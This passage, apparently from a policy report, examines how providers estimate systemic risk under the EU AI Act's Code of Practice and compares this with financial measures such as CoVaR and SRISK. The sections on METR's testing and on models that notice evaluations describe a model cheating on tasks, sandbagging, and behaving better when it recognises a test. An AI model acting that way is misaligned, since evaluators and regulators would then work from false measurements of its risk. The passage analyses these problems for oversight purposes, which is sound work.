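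The AI Office can encourage changes to the Code as new risks emerge, so discrimination could return to the list. But according to the third draft, signatories would have to sign any such update, so companies could refuse the addition.

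## Can the risk of a particular model be estimated?

A company that follows the Code of Practice must estimate how large each systemic risk on its list is and decide whether it is acceptable. Commitments 2 to 4 of the Code's safety and security chapter set out the procedure, and the full text is on the web page *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute. The company must estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but it doesn't have to express either as a number. This is understandable because current methods are so imprecise, but it also makes the company's conclusions hard to check.

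### From a scenario to an estimate

A provider has to complete the whole procedure before it places a model on the market. During development it runs lighter tests, such as automated ones, at points it chooses in advance.

In the last step of identification, the provider describes scenarios in which each harm might happen. For the virology model discussed earlier, one scenario might be that an amateur uses it to get past a laboratory step he couldn't otherwise complete, makes a virus and releases it. The Code specifies "appropriate" scenarios but lets the provider decide how many to write and how detailed to make them.

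The provider then gathers information that doesn't depend on its own model, for instance from incident databases, expert interviews or forecasts. In the virology case, it could find out how often past attempts to make biological weapons failed, and at which step.

The next step is to evaluate the model. Exam questions test the model's knowledge, red-teamers try to provoke unwanted behavior, and human uplift studies compare people who use the model with people who don't. Some testing must be open-ended, to look for unexpected abilities. The results must also be a reasonable guide to the model's behavior outside the test, and other researchers should be able to reproduce them.

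Testers must bring out the model's full abilities, which the Code calls elicitation, at least as well as the attackers in the scenario could. If a criminal gang could connect the model to hacking tools and let it reason for hours, a test in which it answers immediately from memory would understate the risk. Testers should also have suitable access to the version with the fewest safeguards, since someone may bypass those in the released product.

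Outside evaluators must normally test the model too. A provider that searched early and found nobody qualified can go ahead without them, but must count their absence as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The provider then sets out the pathways from the model to the harm (risk modelling) and estimates the harm's probability and severity. It can express the estimate in words, such as a "moderate" risk or an unlikely harm with a high impact, or in numerical ranges, such as a 1 to 3 per cent chance of 10 to 50 million euros of damage.

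A word like "unlikely" can cover very different probabilities. Suppose two companies both describe a 10-billion-euro disaster as "unlikely", but one means a yearly probability of 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in 10,000. The expected damage is 100 million euros a year in the first case and 1 million in the second, and the AI Office couldn't tell the two cases apart from the word alone.

| Step | What the provider has to produce | Does it have to be a number? |
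|---|---|---|
| Identification | Systemic risks and scenarios | No |
| Model evaluation | Test results, with an account of how testers got and scored them | Usually, since most tests produce scores |
| Risk modelling | Pathways from the model to the harm | No |
| Risk estimation | Probability and severity | No |
| Acceptance tiers | Levels of capability that would call for different safeguards | They must be measurable |
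| Safety margin | An allowance for error and change | The Code sets no size |
| Decision to proceed | A detailed justification | No |

The provider records its uncertainty mostly in words too. In its Model Report, the document it sends to the AI Office, the provider has to explain its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the case for release would no longer hold. The Code mentions statistical significance and statistical power among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound, but it doesn't require an error range around the estimate of risk.

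### Tiers, margins and the decision to proceed

For the four risks that the Code names, the provider has to define tiers, which are levels of risk described by what the model can do. At least one tier must be above anything the model has reached, and the provider has to estimate when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier reached so far. It also has to describe in general terms the safeguards it would need at each tier, so reaching a tier doesn't automatically keep a model off the market. For other systemic risks, the provider can use different criteria if tiers don't suit them.

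Suppose a provider sets a tier for cyber offence at solving half of 40 realistic attack tasks, and its model solves 18, or 45 per cent. That score is below the tier, but the sample is small. If the tasks are typical of attack tasks in general, the 95 per cent interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 30 to 60 per cent, so the true rate could be above half.

The safety margin is supposed to deal with this. It has to allow for errors in the assessment, later improvements to the model, and the chance that safeguards will fail. With a margin of ten percentage points, the provider would treat any score of 40 per cent or more as reaching the tier, so its model would need the stronger safeguards, but with a margin of three points the model wouldn't need them. The Code requires only that the margin be appropriate, so in a close case the provider's choice of margin can decide the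 outcome.

The Code also requires providers to define tiers by capability, although the Act defines risk by probability and severity. Adding risk estimates to the tiers is optional. The provider must consider its estimates when deciding whether to proceed, but the Code doesn't specify how much weight to give them. A provider could therefore base its decision almost entirely on test scores and give only the word "moderate" as its risk estimate.

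If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the provider must deal with it before going further. If necessary, it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. It must also add safeguards and repeat the identification, analysis and decision. These requirements apply to developing and using a model as well as selling it. But the provider writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it is the first to answer a question of values, which is how much risk society should bear.

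A provider can skip some of this work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. The new model must not create materially different scenarios, it must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or immaterial differences, and there must be no other known reason to think it riskier. The provider then doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. Comparing two models is easier than estimating the risk of either, because some errors in the test affect both scores equally. But a model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the safe reference if the provider knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risk unacceptable. The comparison may then rest on an assumption about the older model, because the Code hasn't required anyone to measure that model's risk.

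### What guidance the Commission has given

Words such as "appropriate" and "state of the art" leave providers with legal as well as scientific uncertainty. The European Commission has begun to publish interpretations of the Code. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets Commitment 8, on who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. It analyses the wording, context and purpose of the rules, draws on practice in other safety-critical industries, and offers a detailed checklist. A provider can use the document to decide which executive should be responsible for a risk, but not how large a safety margin should be.

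The AI Office has given some guidance on estimation in meetings with the companies that signed the Code. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the Office explained at a July 2026 meeting how information about people's use of a model after release can complement earlier tests. A company that assumed hardly anyone would ask its model about viruses could check that assumption against what people actually ask, provided it can do so without invading their privacy.

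The meeting also dealt with "marginal-risk" clauses, which allow a company to judge its model by the risk it adds to what other companies' models already pose. If a competitor has released a model that helps hackers, for example, a company might argue that releasing another makes little difference. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German trade report in Digital Magazin, explains that the AI Office would accept such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict requirements for evidence and procedure. This seems sensible, because several companies could otherwise justify lower standards by pointing to one another. A company making this argument would also have to estimate the difference between two risks when it may be unable to estimate either.

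### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial very similar to the hypothetical volunteer trial described earlier. The trial was worth running because leading language models were outscoring experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but few researchers had checked whether the models helped anyone do laboratory work. Earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants or were short.

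Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with language models or with the internet alone. The novices attempted a series of tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic material. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which prevented them from choosing the most interesting comparison afterwards. Independent adjudicators judged the results, so that researchers who knew which group a result came from could not give it the benefit of the doubt.

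Four of the 77 people in the group with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). If one more person in the first group had succeeded, the two rates would have been almost identical.

Too few people succeeded for the trial to show that the models were useless to novices. By a standard approximation, the ratio between the two success rates could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the models could have greatly reduced the success rate or nearly tripled it. A trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent would need roughly 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part.

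The individual tasks provided more data, because many volunteers who failed to finish the sequence still completed parts of it. Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled the tasks and estimated an uplift of 1.4 times for a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The language models may therefore have reduced success by about a quarter or raised it to more than two and a half times what it would have been. The central estimate suggests some benefit, but because Hong and colleagues designed this analysis after seeing the results, it deserves less confidence than the planned comparison, which found no benefit.

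The trial was probably the best evidence of its kind when it came out, but a provider still couldn't simply put its result into a Model Report. It tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones have since overtaken them. It also had no group using an older model, so it can't show whether the risk is specific to the most advanced ones.

A model's risk also depends on people other than novices using an ordinary chatbot. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds that biological evaluations have concentrated on standard public versions of models. They have less consistently covered trusted-access programmes, which give approved users access on different terms. If a company relaxes the safeguards for approved biologists, a test of the public version may provide little information about what happens when one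 of those biologists has bad intentions or loses a password.

### What happens when a model cheats

Software tasks are easier to test than laboratory work, because a computer can run them thousands of times, but they can be just as hard to score. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. This measures how much work a model can do on its own. It doesn't measure risk, but the Code lists autonomy among the possible sources of systemic risk.

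When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some tasks. The result depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

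Each method has a flaw. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task without cheating. Counting these attempts as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do, although finding the shortcut may also have taken skill. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the interval then ran from less than two working days to more than five working years.

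METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to assess the model. If a provider had, hypothetically, set a tier at 24 hours, the model would fall below it on the standard method and above it on the other two. More computing time wouldn't have resolved this, because the disagreement is about what should count as success.

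### Models that notice they are being tested

An evaluation can also mislead when the model recognises it. A language model may pick up clues that it is being tested, such as an artificial-looking company name or a task with an obvious trap in it, and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Measuring its behaviour more precisely in the same test would not reveal the difference, just as a better speed camera can't show how a driver who slows down for it drives elsewhere.

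The Code's definition of deception includes a model "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing", which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging makes a dangerous model look incapable. A model might also look safer than it is by showing its full ability but behaving better than usual during an evaluation, for example by refusing a harmful request that it would accept from a real customer.

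Suppose a model would do something harmful in 10 per cent of situations of a certain kind. It recognises nine out of ten tests as tests and behaves well in all of those. In the rest it behaves as usual, so testers observe harm in only 1 per cent of all tests. Running 100,000 tests instead of 1,000 would make the 1 per cent estimate much more precise, but no closer to the true 10 per cent. Statistical intervals cover chance variation, whereas this error arises because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

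The Code requires providers to use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise such deception. They can make tests more realistic, train the model further to bring out abilities it might be hiding, or read the reasoning it writes before it answers. These methods help but have limits. Even a realistic test of an attack on a power station can't use a real power station. The written reasoning may not reflect what led to the answer. The Code also acknowledges that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances harder to identify, presumably because the model learns to avoid only what the testers know how to spot.

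Rare behaviour is difficult to measure even if the model never notices a test. If testers see no harm in n independent attempts, the highest rate still consistent with this, at 95 per cent confidence, is approximately:

Upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 attempts without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the earlier service with ten million conversations a day would have 10,000 harmful ones daily. To bring the upper limit down to one in a million, testers would need about three million attempts without a failure, and a person or a program would have to check the answers. The number of conversations is much larger after release, which is a good reason to use information from that period. But that information is little help with a catastrophe that the company must prevent the first time.

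Safety benchmarks are also still in development, according to a report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The report proposes using them alongside capability tests, so that either could prompt closer scrutiny. This would catch a moderately capable model that behaves unusually badly, although a model that recognises when it is being tested could pass both.

### Building up a risk from its parts

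Test scores do not yet provide estimates of harm. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that no existing cybersecurity benchmark links specific scores to specific threats. A company may know that its model solves 60 per cent of a set of hacking exercises without knowing whether the model could help a professional break into a power grid.

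SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has tried to fill this gap with quantitative models of attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) sets out nine such models. Each begins with the risk from attackers who have no help from AI, and then estimates what changes when they do. Roughly, the expected damage in a year is:

Damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack

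Suppose 100 criminals each make 10 attacks a year, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs the victim 500,000 euros. The expected damage is 10 million euros a year. AI then brings in 20 per cent more criminals, lets each make 50 per cent more attacks, raises the success rate by half, to 3 per cent, and increases the damage per success by 20 per cent. No factor rises by more than half, but together they multiply the expected damage by 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.2, or 3.24, to 32.4 million euros. These figures are invented, but they show why the researchers estimate the factors separately. A test of whether a model can write malicious code covers only part of one factor, the success rate.

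The probability of success depends on whether the attacker can get into a network, move through it and do the damage without being stopped. SaferAI's models break attacks into steps like these using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. If attackers without AI nearly always fail at one step, a small improvement there can matter more than a large improvement at a step they already find easy. The 2025 paper on benchmark data gives navigating a large codebase as a possible bottleneck.

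To connect these steps to AI, the researchers use scores on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses flaws in real software. There is no formula for turning a score into a success rate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains that the links between capability and risk are too complex to calculate directly, so experts estimate what each quantity would be at several levels of capability.

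The experts follow a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). They study the question, make their own estimates, discuss their reasons with each other, and revise their estimates. The organisers then combine the results. Each estimate includes a best guess, an interval, and the expert's confidence that the interval contains the true value. In the usual version, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it.

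SaferAI also had language models stand in for experts and compared their estimates with those of humans. Using models makes it practical to estimate hundreds of values, which would exhaust a human panel. But if the simulated experts agree with the human ones, that may be because both learned from the same articles. Ten copies of one language model also hardly count as ten independent opinions, and the narrow spread of their estimates could create false confidence.

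The researchers then combine the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of quantities in which the probability of each depends on the ones before it. A computer draws a value for every quantity from its estimated range, calculates the resulting damage, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible totals. The SaferAI report examines how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty in the total, which shows where more evidence would be most useful.

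The case for this approach rests partly on nuclear power, where the American regulator has for decades used expert judgement to estimate the risk of accidents. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because pumps and valves have failure records and don't adapt to risk assessments, whereas criminals do adapt, and the 2025 papers acknowledge that some of the threats have no close precedent. These models are still worth using because their estimates are specific enough to test, unlike a rating such as "moderate". If an expert estimates that AI raises the success rate at a given step from 5 to 8 per cent, another expert can dispute the figure, and later evidence may show who was right.

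### How quickly the ranges widen

The following example uses an invented starting range and does not estimate any real risk. Suppose experts think a novice without AI has between a 0.1 and a 1 per cent chance of completing a certain task, a tenfold range. Suppose also that AI multiplies that chance by between 0.74 and 2.62, the interval Hong and colleagues found for a typical task in the laboratory trial.

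Lowest value: 0.1% × 0.74 = 0.074%

Highest value: 1% × 2.62 = 2.62%

The highest value is about 35 times the lowest, even before anyone estimates how many people would try or how much harm a success would do.

The figure of 35 is somewhat pessimistic, since it assumes that both quantities could be at their extremes together. If the two errors are independent, both ranges are 95 per cent intervals, and the values are spread symmetrically on a logarithmic scale, the combined interval is narrower:

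e^√((ln 10)² + (ln 3.54)²) ≈ 14

Here 3.54 is 2.62 divided by 0.74. So the combined range is about fourteenfold, roughly what a simulation like SaferAI's would produce. Adding a tenfold range for the severity of the harm would bring it back up to about 33-fold. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If experts tend to overestimate both how capable novices are and how much AI helps them, the errors go in the same direction and the range is wider.

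The more serious mistake would be to treat uplift on a task as uplift in attacks, because the same result on a typical task is compatible with very different changes in the chance of a successful attack. Suppose an attack requires five steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success. The chance of completing all five is about 3.1 per cent. If AI multiplies the success rate by 1.4 at one step, the chance of completing all five rises to about 4.4 per cent, also 1.4 times as high. If it does so at every step, the chance rises to about 16.8 per cent, which is 5.4 times as high. If the attacker also needs a material they can't get, the chance is zero however much AI helps with the steps.

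Estimates with such wide ranges can still be useful. The provider can proceed if the whole range lies below the level of risk a society would tolerate, and shouldn't if the whole range lies above it. The decision is hardest when the tolerable level falls inside the range, and for a harm that could kill many people, that level may be very low.

### How companies word what they find

Companies tend to report whether a model has reached a threshold, rather than the probability that it will cause harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, states that the company is "treating" its three new models as having High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. High is a level on OpenAI's own scale. Treating a model as High is a decision about safeguards, which OpenAI can make without being sure that the model has reached that level. The card is more definite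 about AI self-improvement, stating that none of the three models reaches the High threshold.

In August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had reached Critical, the top level, in cybersecurity. The public couldn't tell from this whether OpenAI thought the chance was 5 per cent or 80. On 1 September the company named Astra its first model at the Critical level, so the cautious wording was justified in this case.

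By contrast, in September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, placed Claude Opus 5.5 below its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. "Below the threshold" sounds more reassuring than "cannot rule out", but companies could use either phrase for the same evidence. For the cyber-offence model that scored just under its tier, for example, a company could truthfully report either that the score was below the tier or that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached it.

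The two real statements also concern different dangers and use different companies' thresholds, so they can't show which model is riskier. GovAI finds the same problem even within biology, where providers use different methods, compare their models with different things, and report the results differently. It argues that the current rules leave providers considerable discretion over all of this, and offers nine recommendations, partly to make assessments more comparable.

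The wording matters less if a company adopts strong safeguards whenever it is in doubt. That policy is reasonable when the safeguards have few drawbacks. It is harder to sustain when they also stop vaccine researchers from getting answers or delay a product that competitors are about to match. The company then has a reason to prefer the more reassuring of two accurate descriptions.

The AI Office is in a better position than the public to notice this. Providers that follow the Code must give it all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. The public gets at most a summary, which providers must publish only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

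## Has finance managed to measure systemic risk?

Economists can calculate a figure for a bank's systemic risk, and regulators use a score to decide how much extra capital the largest banks must hold. But the results depend heavily on what one chooses to measure, and the best-known measures estimate how bad a crisis would be without estimating how likely it is. Critics of the AI Act often contrast it with financial regulation, where systemic risk seems better quantified. Hacker and colleagues call finance a "clear, quantitative precedent" and cite work in which O'Halloran and Nowaczyk claim to show how to make the concept technically workable.

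### The system's losses when one bank is in trouble

Banks usually measure their own risk by value at risk (VaR), a loss that they expect to exceed only rarely. If a bank's shares have a weekly VaR of 16 per cent at the 99 per cent level, they should lose more than 16 per cent of their value in only one week out of a hundred. VaR does not show what happens to other banks in that week.

Adrian and Brunnermeier (2016), in *CoVaR*, therefore calculate the VaR of the whole financial sector on the condition that one bank is in distress. The "Co" stands for "conditional", and the definition is:

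Pr(sector's loss ≤ CoVaR, given that the bank's loss equals its VaR) = q

Pr means probability, and q is the chosen confidence level, such as 99 per cent. To isolate the part of the risk that goes with the bank's distress, they subtract the CoVaR for an ordinary week:

ΔCoVaR = CoVaR when the bank's loss equals its VaR − CoVaR when the bank's loss is at its median

In an invented example, the sector has a 1 in 100 chance of losing more than 6 per cent in a week when the bank does as well as usual, and a 1 in 100 chance of losing more than 10 per cent in a week when the bank loses 16 per cent. ΔCoVaR is the difference, 4 percentage points.

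The main way to estimate this is quantile regression, which fits a line along the edge of the data instead of through the middle. The slope of the line, β, shows how much the sector's extreme loss grows for each point that the bank loses:

ΔCoVaR = β × (bank's VaR − bank's median loss)

If the bank's median loss is zero, β in the example is 0.25, because 0.25 × 16 = 4.

Adrian and Brunnermeier applied the method to 1,823 American financial companies, using weekly share prices from 1971 to 2013. Larger companies, those with more debt, and those that funded long-term assets with short-term borrowing tended to have a higher ΔCoVaR later. With data only up to the end of 2006, the method accounted for more than a third of the differences in ΔCoVaR between companies during the 2007–09 crisis. That is a respectable result, but it is a forecast of ΔCoVaR, not of the damage each company did.

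Extreme losses are also rare by definition. The average company in the sample had 736 weeks of data, about 14 years, so its worst 1 per cent was about seven weeks.

Adrian and Brunnermeier stress that ΔCoVaR does not establish causation. If a fall in house prices hits a bank and the rest of the sector at once, the bank's ΔCoVaR will be high even if it harmed nobody. They see this as partly an advantage, because the measure can pick up small banks that hold the same investments and are "systemic as a herd". If a large bank splits into ten identical small ones, each has the same ΔCoVaR in percentage terms as the original, so a bank can't make the risk disappear by dividing itself up. But they advise against making ΔCoVaR an explicit target for regulators or using it to set taxes, because it doesn't separate spillovers from shared exposure and it changes as banks respond to regulation.

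### The capital a bank would lack in a crisis

Instead of starting from a bank in distress, Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, start from a general fall in the stock market and estimate how much capital each financial company would then lack. Their formula is:

SRISK = kD − (1 − k)(1 − LRMES)W

- D is the company's debt, as recorded in its accounts.
- W is the market value of its equity, meaning what all its shares are worth today.
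- k is the share of its assets that a prudent company would fund with equity, which they set at 8 per cent.
- LRMES (long-run marginal expected shortfall) is the fraction of its equity value that the company would be expected to lose if the market fell by more than 10 per cent in a month.

Take a bank with debt of 90 billion euros and equity worth 10 billion, and assume that its equity would lose half its value in such a month:

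SRISK = 0.08 × 90 − 0.92 × 0.5 × 10 = 7.2 − 4.6 = 2.6

The bank would be 2.6 billion euros short. After the fall, its equity would be worth 5 billion and its debt would still be 90 billion, which makes 95 billion in all. It would need equity equal to 8 per cent of that total, or 7.6 billion. If its equity lost just 20 per cent, it would have 8 billion and need 7.84 billion, leaving a surplus of 0.16 billion.

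Brownlees and Engle estimate LRMES, which company accounts don't report, from past share prices, using a statistical model in which volatility and correlation change over time. They simulate many possible months, keep those in which the market falls by more than 10 per cent, and average the company's losses in them. To get a system-wide total, they add up the shortfalls but ignore the surpluses, since healthy banks are unlikely to lend their spare capital to failing ones in a crisis.

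SRISK performed impressively in some ways when applied to the 2007–09 crisis. In early 2005, Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers already had the largest capital shortfalls by this measure. The total for large American financial companies was close to $100 billion until July 2007, quadrupled in about six months, and peaked at about $800 billion after Lehman failed in September 2008. But before July 2007, SRISK showed adequate capital at Citigroup and the insurer AIG, which later became leading sources of the shortfall.

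Brownlees and Engle also tested whether SRISK in March 2008 helped predict which of 95 companies would receive emergency money from the Federal Reserve, and how much. A model based on size, volatility, type of business and recent losses explained 18.2 per cent of the variation, by a rough measure of fit. Adding SRISK raised this to 21.5 per cent, a statistically significant but modest improvement. Emergency money is also an imperfect measure of need, because politics and the companies' incentives affected who received it.

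### How much the measures disagree

A 2012 survey by Bisias and colleagues covered 31 measures of systemic risk, and economists have proposed more since. Brownlees and Engle compared their ranking of companies with rankings based on other risk measures and on simple firm characteristics. The correlations were mostly positive but modest.

Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because the measures capture different things. Adrian and Brunnermeier give the example of a venture capital firm whose returns depend mostly on its own bets. It would suffer badly in a general crisis, but its own failure would hardly affect anyone else. The firm would rank as risky on a measure of how much a crisis harms it, but not on a measure of how much it harms the system. SRISK is closer to the first approach because it starts from the crisis, although it also gives more weight to large companies. A regulator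 choosing a measure is therefore also deciding which kind of danger matters.

Even measures of the same thing can disagree. Brownlees and Engle report a comparison of SRISK with official stress tests, in which supervisors calculate how banks would cope with a severe recession. In the United States, the two gave similar rankings when the supervisors' shortfalls were measured against total assets, but substantially different ones when the shortfalls were measured against risk-weighted assets, which give safer loans less weight. The differences were even larger in Europe.

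The size of the shortfall also depends on k, which somebody has to choose. Brownlees and Engle based their 8 per cent on what well-managed banks hold in normal times. By their rough calculation, Wells Fargo averaged around 10 per cent from 2009 to 2011, while JPMorgan was closer to 7. For the bank in the example, these choices give the following results, in billions of euros:

| Value of k | Equity falls by 20 per cent | Equity falls by 50 per cent |
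|---|---|---|
| 7 per cent | Surplus of 1.14 | Shortfall of 1.65 |
| 8 per cent | Surplus of 0.16 | Shortfall of 2.60 |
| 10 per cent | Shortfall of 1.80 | Shortfall of 4.50 |

Raising k from 7 to 10 per cent almost triples the larger shortfall and turns a surplus into a shortfall in the milder case. NYU Stern V-Lab, which publishes SRISK figures online, uses 8 per cent for most regions but 5.5 per cent for Europe because accounting standards differ. Brownlees and Engle found that reasonable changes to k left the ranking of companies largely stable, so SRISK is more reliable for comparing banks than for deciding how much capital any one of them needs.

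SRISK also leaves out commitments that don't appear on the balance sheet. Iyengar, Luo and colleagues (2017) object that it relies on share prices without much checking against companies' financial statements, and propose a measure built from those statements. Share prices may not reflect dangers that investors haven't noticed. Adrian and Brunnermeier describe a related "volatility paradox", in which calm markets encourage companies to take more risk. A measure based only on current prices can therefore be at its lowest while the danger is growing, so they also designed a forward-looking version of their own measure.

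Crises are so rare that it is hard to establish which measure is best. Giglio, Kelly and Pruitt found in 2015 that many measures did little to predict severe economic downturns. Brownlees and Engle reply that SRISK was not among the measures tested, and that the American data, from 1946 to 2011, contained only a few financial crises. The second objection is fair, but it also applies to the evidence for SRISK, most of which comes from a single crisis.

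### The score for global banks

Regulators mostly avoid these difficulties by using a simpler method. Each year the Financial Stability Board, an international body that the G20 countries set up after the 2008 crisis, publishes a list of global systemically important banks. The list rests on a score designed by the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from the major economies. The Chinese financial news outlet 第一财经, in *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), explains that the score combines 13 indicators in five categories:

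- size
- interconnectedness, meaning links to other financial companies
- substitutability, or how easily others could take over the bank's services
- complexity
- activity across borders

Banks above a cut-off score go on the list, and supervisors can add others at their discretion. The November 2026 list has 29 banks in five groups. Each group has its own extra capital requirement, set as a share of a bank's risk-weighted assets. According to Portfolio.hu's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026), regulators try to keep the top group empty to discourage banks from growing into it.

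| Group | Extra capital | Number of banks | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 per cent | 0 | None |
| 4 | 2.5 per cent | 1 | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 2.0 per cent | 5 | HSBC, BNP Paribas |
| 2 | 1.5 per cent | 7 | Barclays, UBS |
| 1 | 1.0 per cent | 16 | Deutsche Bank, ING |

A bank with one trillion euros in risk-weighted assets would need a buffer of 10 billion euros in the lowest group and 25 billion in JPMorgan's. BNP Paribas moved up a group in 2026, which raised its buffer from 1.5 to 2 per cent. Gandel (2026) reports in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* that the new buffers take effect in January 2028 and that the Federal Reserve sets its own buffers for American banks.

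The score estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do, but not how likely the bank is to fail. None of the five categories covers how much capital a bank has or whether its borrowers are likely to repay, so two banks with the same business would get the same score even if one had twice as much capital as the other. JPMorgan ranks highest because its failure would do the most damage.

CoVaR has the same limitation by design. At the 99 per cent level, Adrian and Brunnermeier define a bank's distress as its worst week in a hundred, so distress is equally likely for a cautious bank and a reckless one. SRISK partly reflects a bank's weakness, because heavy debt raises the shortfall, but it assumes a market crash without estimating its probability. The AI Act's definition of risk requires both probability and severity, and none of these three measures provides both.

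### The MetLife case

American regulators have argued about whether they need to assess probability. After the 2008 crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators under the Treasury Secretary. The Council can designate a company other than a bank for stricter supervision if the company's "material financial distress" could threaten the country's financial stability. MetLife, the largest American life insurer, sued after the Council designated it.

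In March 2016, in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Judge Rosemary Collyer of the US District Court for the District of Columbia rescinded the designation. She accepted that the Council could designate a company like MetLife. But according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's *MetLife Wins Court Ruling Removing FSOC’s “Too-Big-to-Fail” Designation* (2016), she found that the Council had broken its own published standards by not assessing how likely MetLife was to get into distress. She wrote that two of the Council's definitions were "ignored or, at least, abandoned" during the process. An agency may change its interpretation of a law, but it has to explain why.

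Hughes Hubbard's *Risk is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2016) identifies a second ground for the ruling: the Council had failed to consider the costs of designation as well as its benefits. The judge did not find that MetLife was safe. The Treasury Secretary, Jack Lew, protested that the ruling would leave one of the world's largest and most interconnected financial companies with even less oversight than before the crisis. The government appealed but later dropped the case.

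Under its 2019 guidance, the Council had to assess the likelihood of distress and weigh costs against benefits before designating a company. Its 2023 guidance removed both requirements. In March 2026, the Council proposed to bring them back, as the law firm Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) explains. Under the proposal, it would also look first at risky activities across the market and designate single companies only as a backstop. According to the US Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of a July meeting, the Council was still working on a final version.

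The Council adopted the likelihood test, dropped it and then proposed it again, with no breakthrough in measurement to explain the changes. As with the burden of proof under the AI Act, the argument is largely about who should bear the consequences of uncertainty. The test may let a company escape supervision because nobody can estimate its chances of failing, but dropping the test may subject a healthy company to expensive rules because of a very unlikely disaster. Finance has not settled this disagreement, which is about values as well as science.

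### What AI law could borrow

The bank score shows that a regulator can do something useful without knowing the probability of a disaster. Unlike the bank score, Annex XIII, the AI Act's list of criteria for designating models, doesn't weight its criteria or sort models into groups with different duties. It includes the number of business users, but not whether they could switch to another model. A thousand firms that could switch within an hour are less exposed than a hundred hospitals that couldn't. The bank score addresses this kind of difference by including substitutability.

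Regulators could also adapt the idea behind CoVaR to study whether models fail together. Suppose two models used to screen job applications each reject 5 per cent of good candidates. If their errors are independent, both will reject 25 of every 10,000 good candidates. If the second model rejects 60 per cent of the good candidates that the first rejects, both will reject 300 of every 10,000. Testers can measure this overlap by giving both models the same applications, without waiting for a crisis. They would still need to know which employers use which model to estimate how many people the shared errors affect.

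An AI version of SRISK would be much harder to build. Banks publish audited accounts, so anyone can find D. Investors set W every trading day, and decades of prices provide an imperfect basis for LRMES. No public accounts show how much hospitals, banks or government offices depend on each AI model. If a developer is publicly traded, its share price mainly reflects expected profits, not the harm its models may do to other people. Leading models are also replaced so quickly that none is likely to accumulate close to the 14 years of data that the average company in the CoVaR study had.

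The harms from AI are also less alike than financial losses, which can be measured in money. The remedy for a financial shortfall can be measured in money too, since a bank that would lack 2.6 billion euros in a crisis can raise that amount beforehand. Extra capital at an AI company might pay compensation after an epidemic or a large cyberattack, but it would not stop either from spreading. Hacker and colleagues add that AI systems are more opaque than financial markets and have stronger feedback between the technology and its users, so methods from finance would need substantial changes.

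Economists can also check their measures against a few real cases in which banks failed and losses spread. AI has had serious incidents, including the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but no breakdown comparable to the 2008 financial crisis. For most of the risks named in the Code of Practice, researchers therefore have no past crisis against which to test whether a measure would have given a warning.

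## How do other platform and AI laws draw the line?

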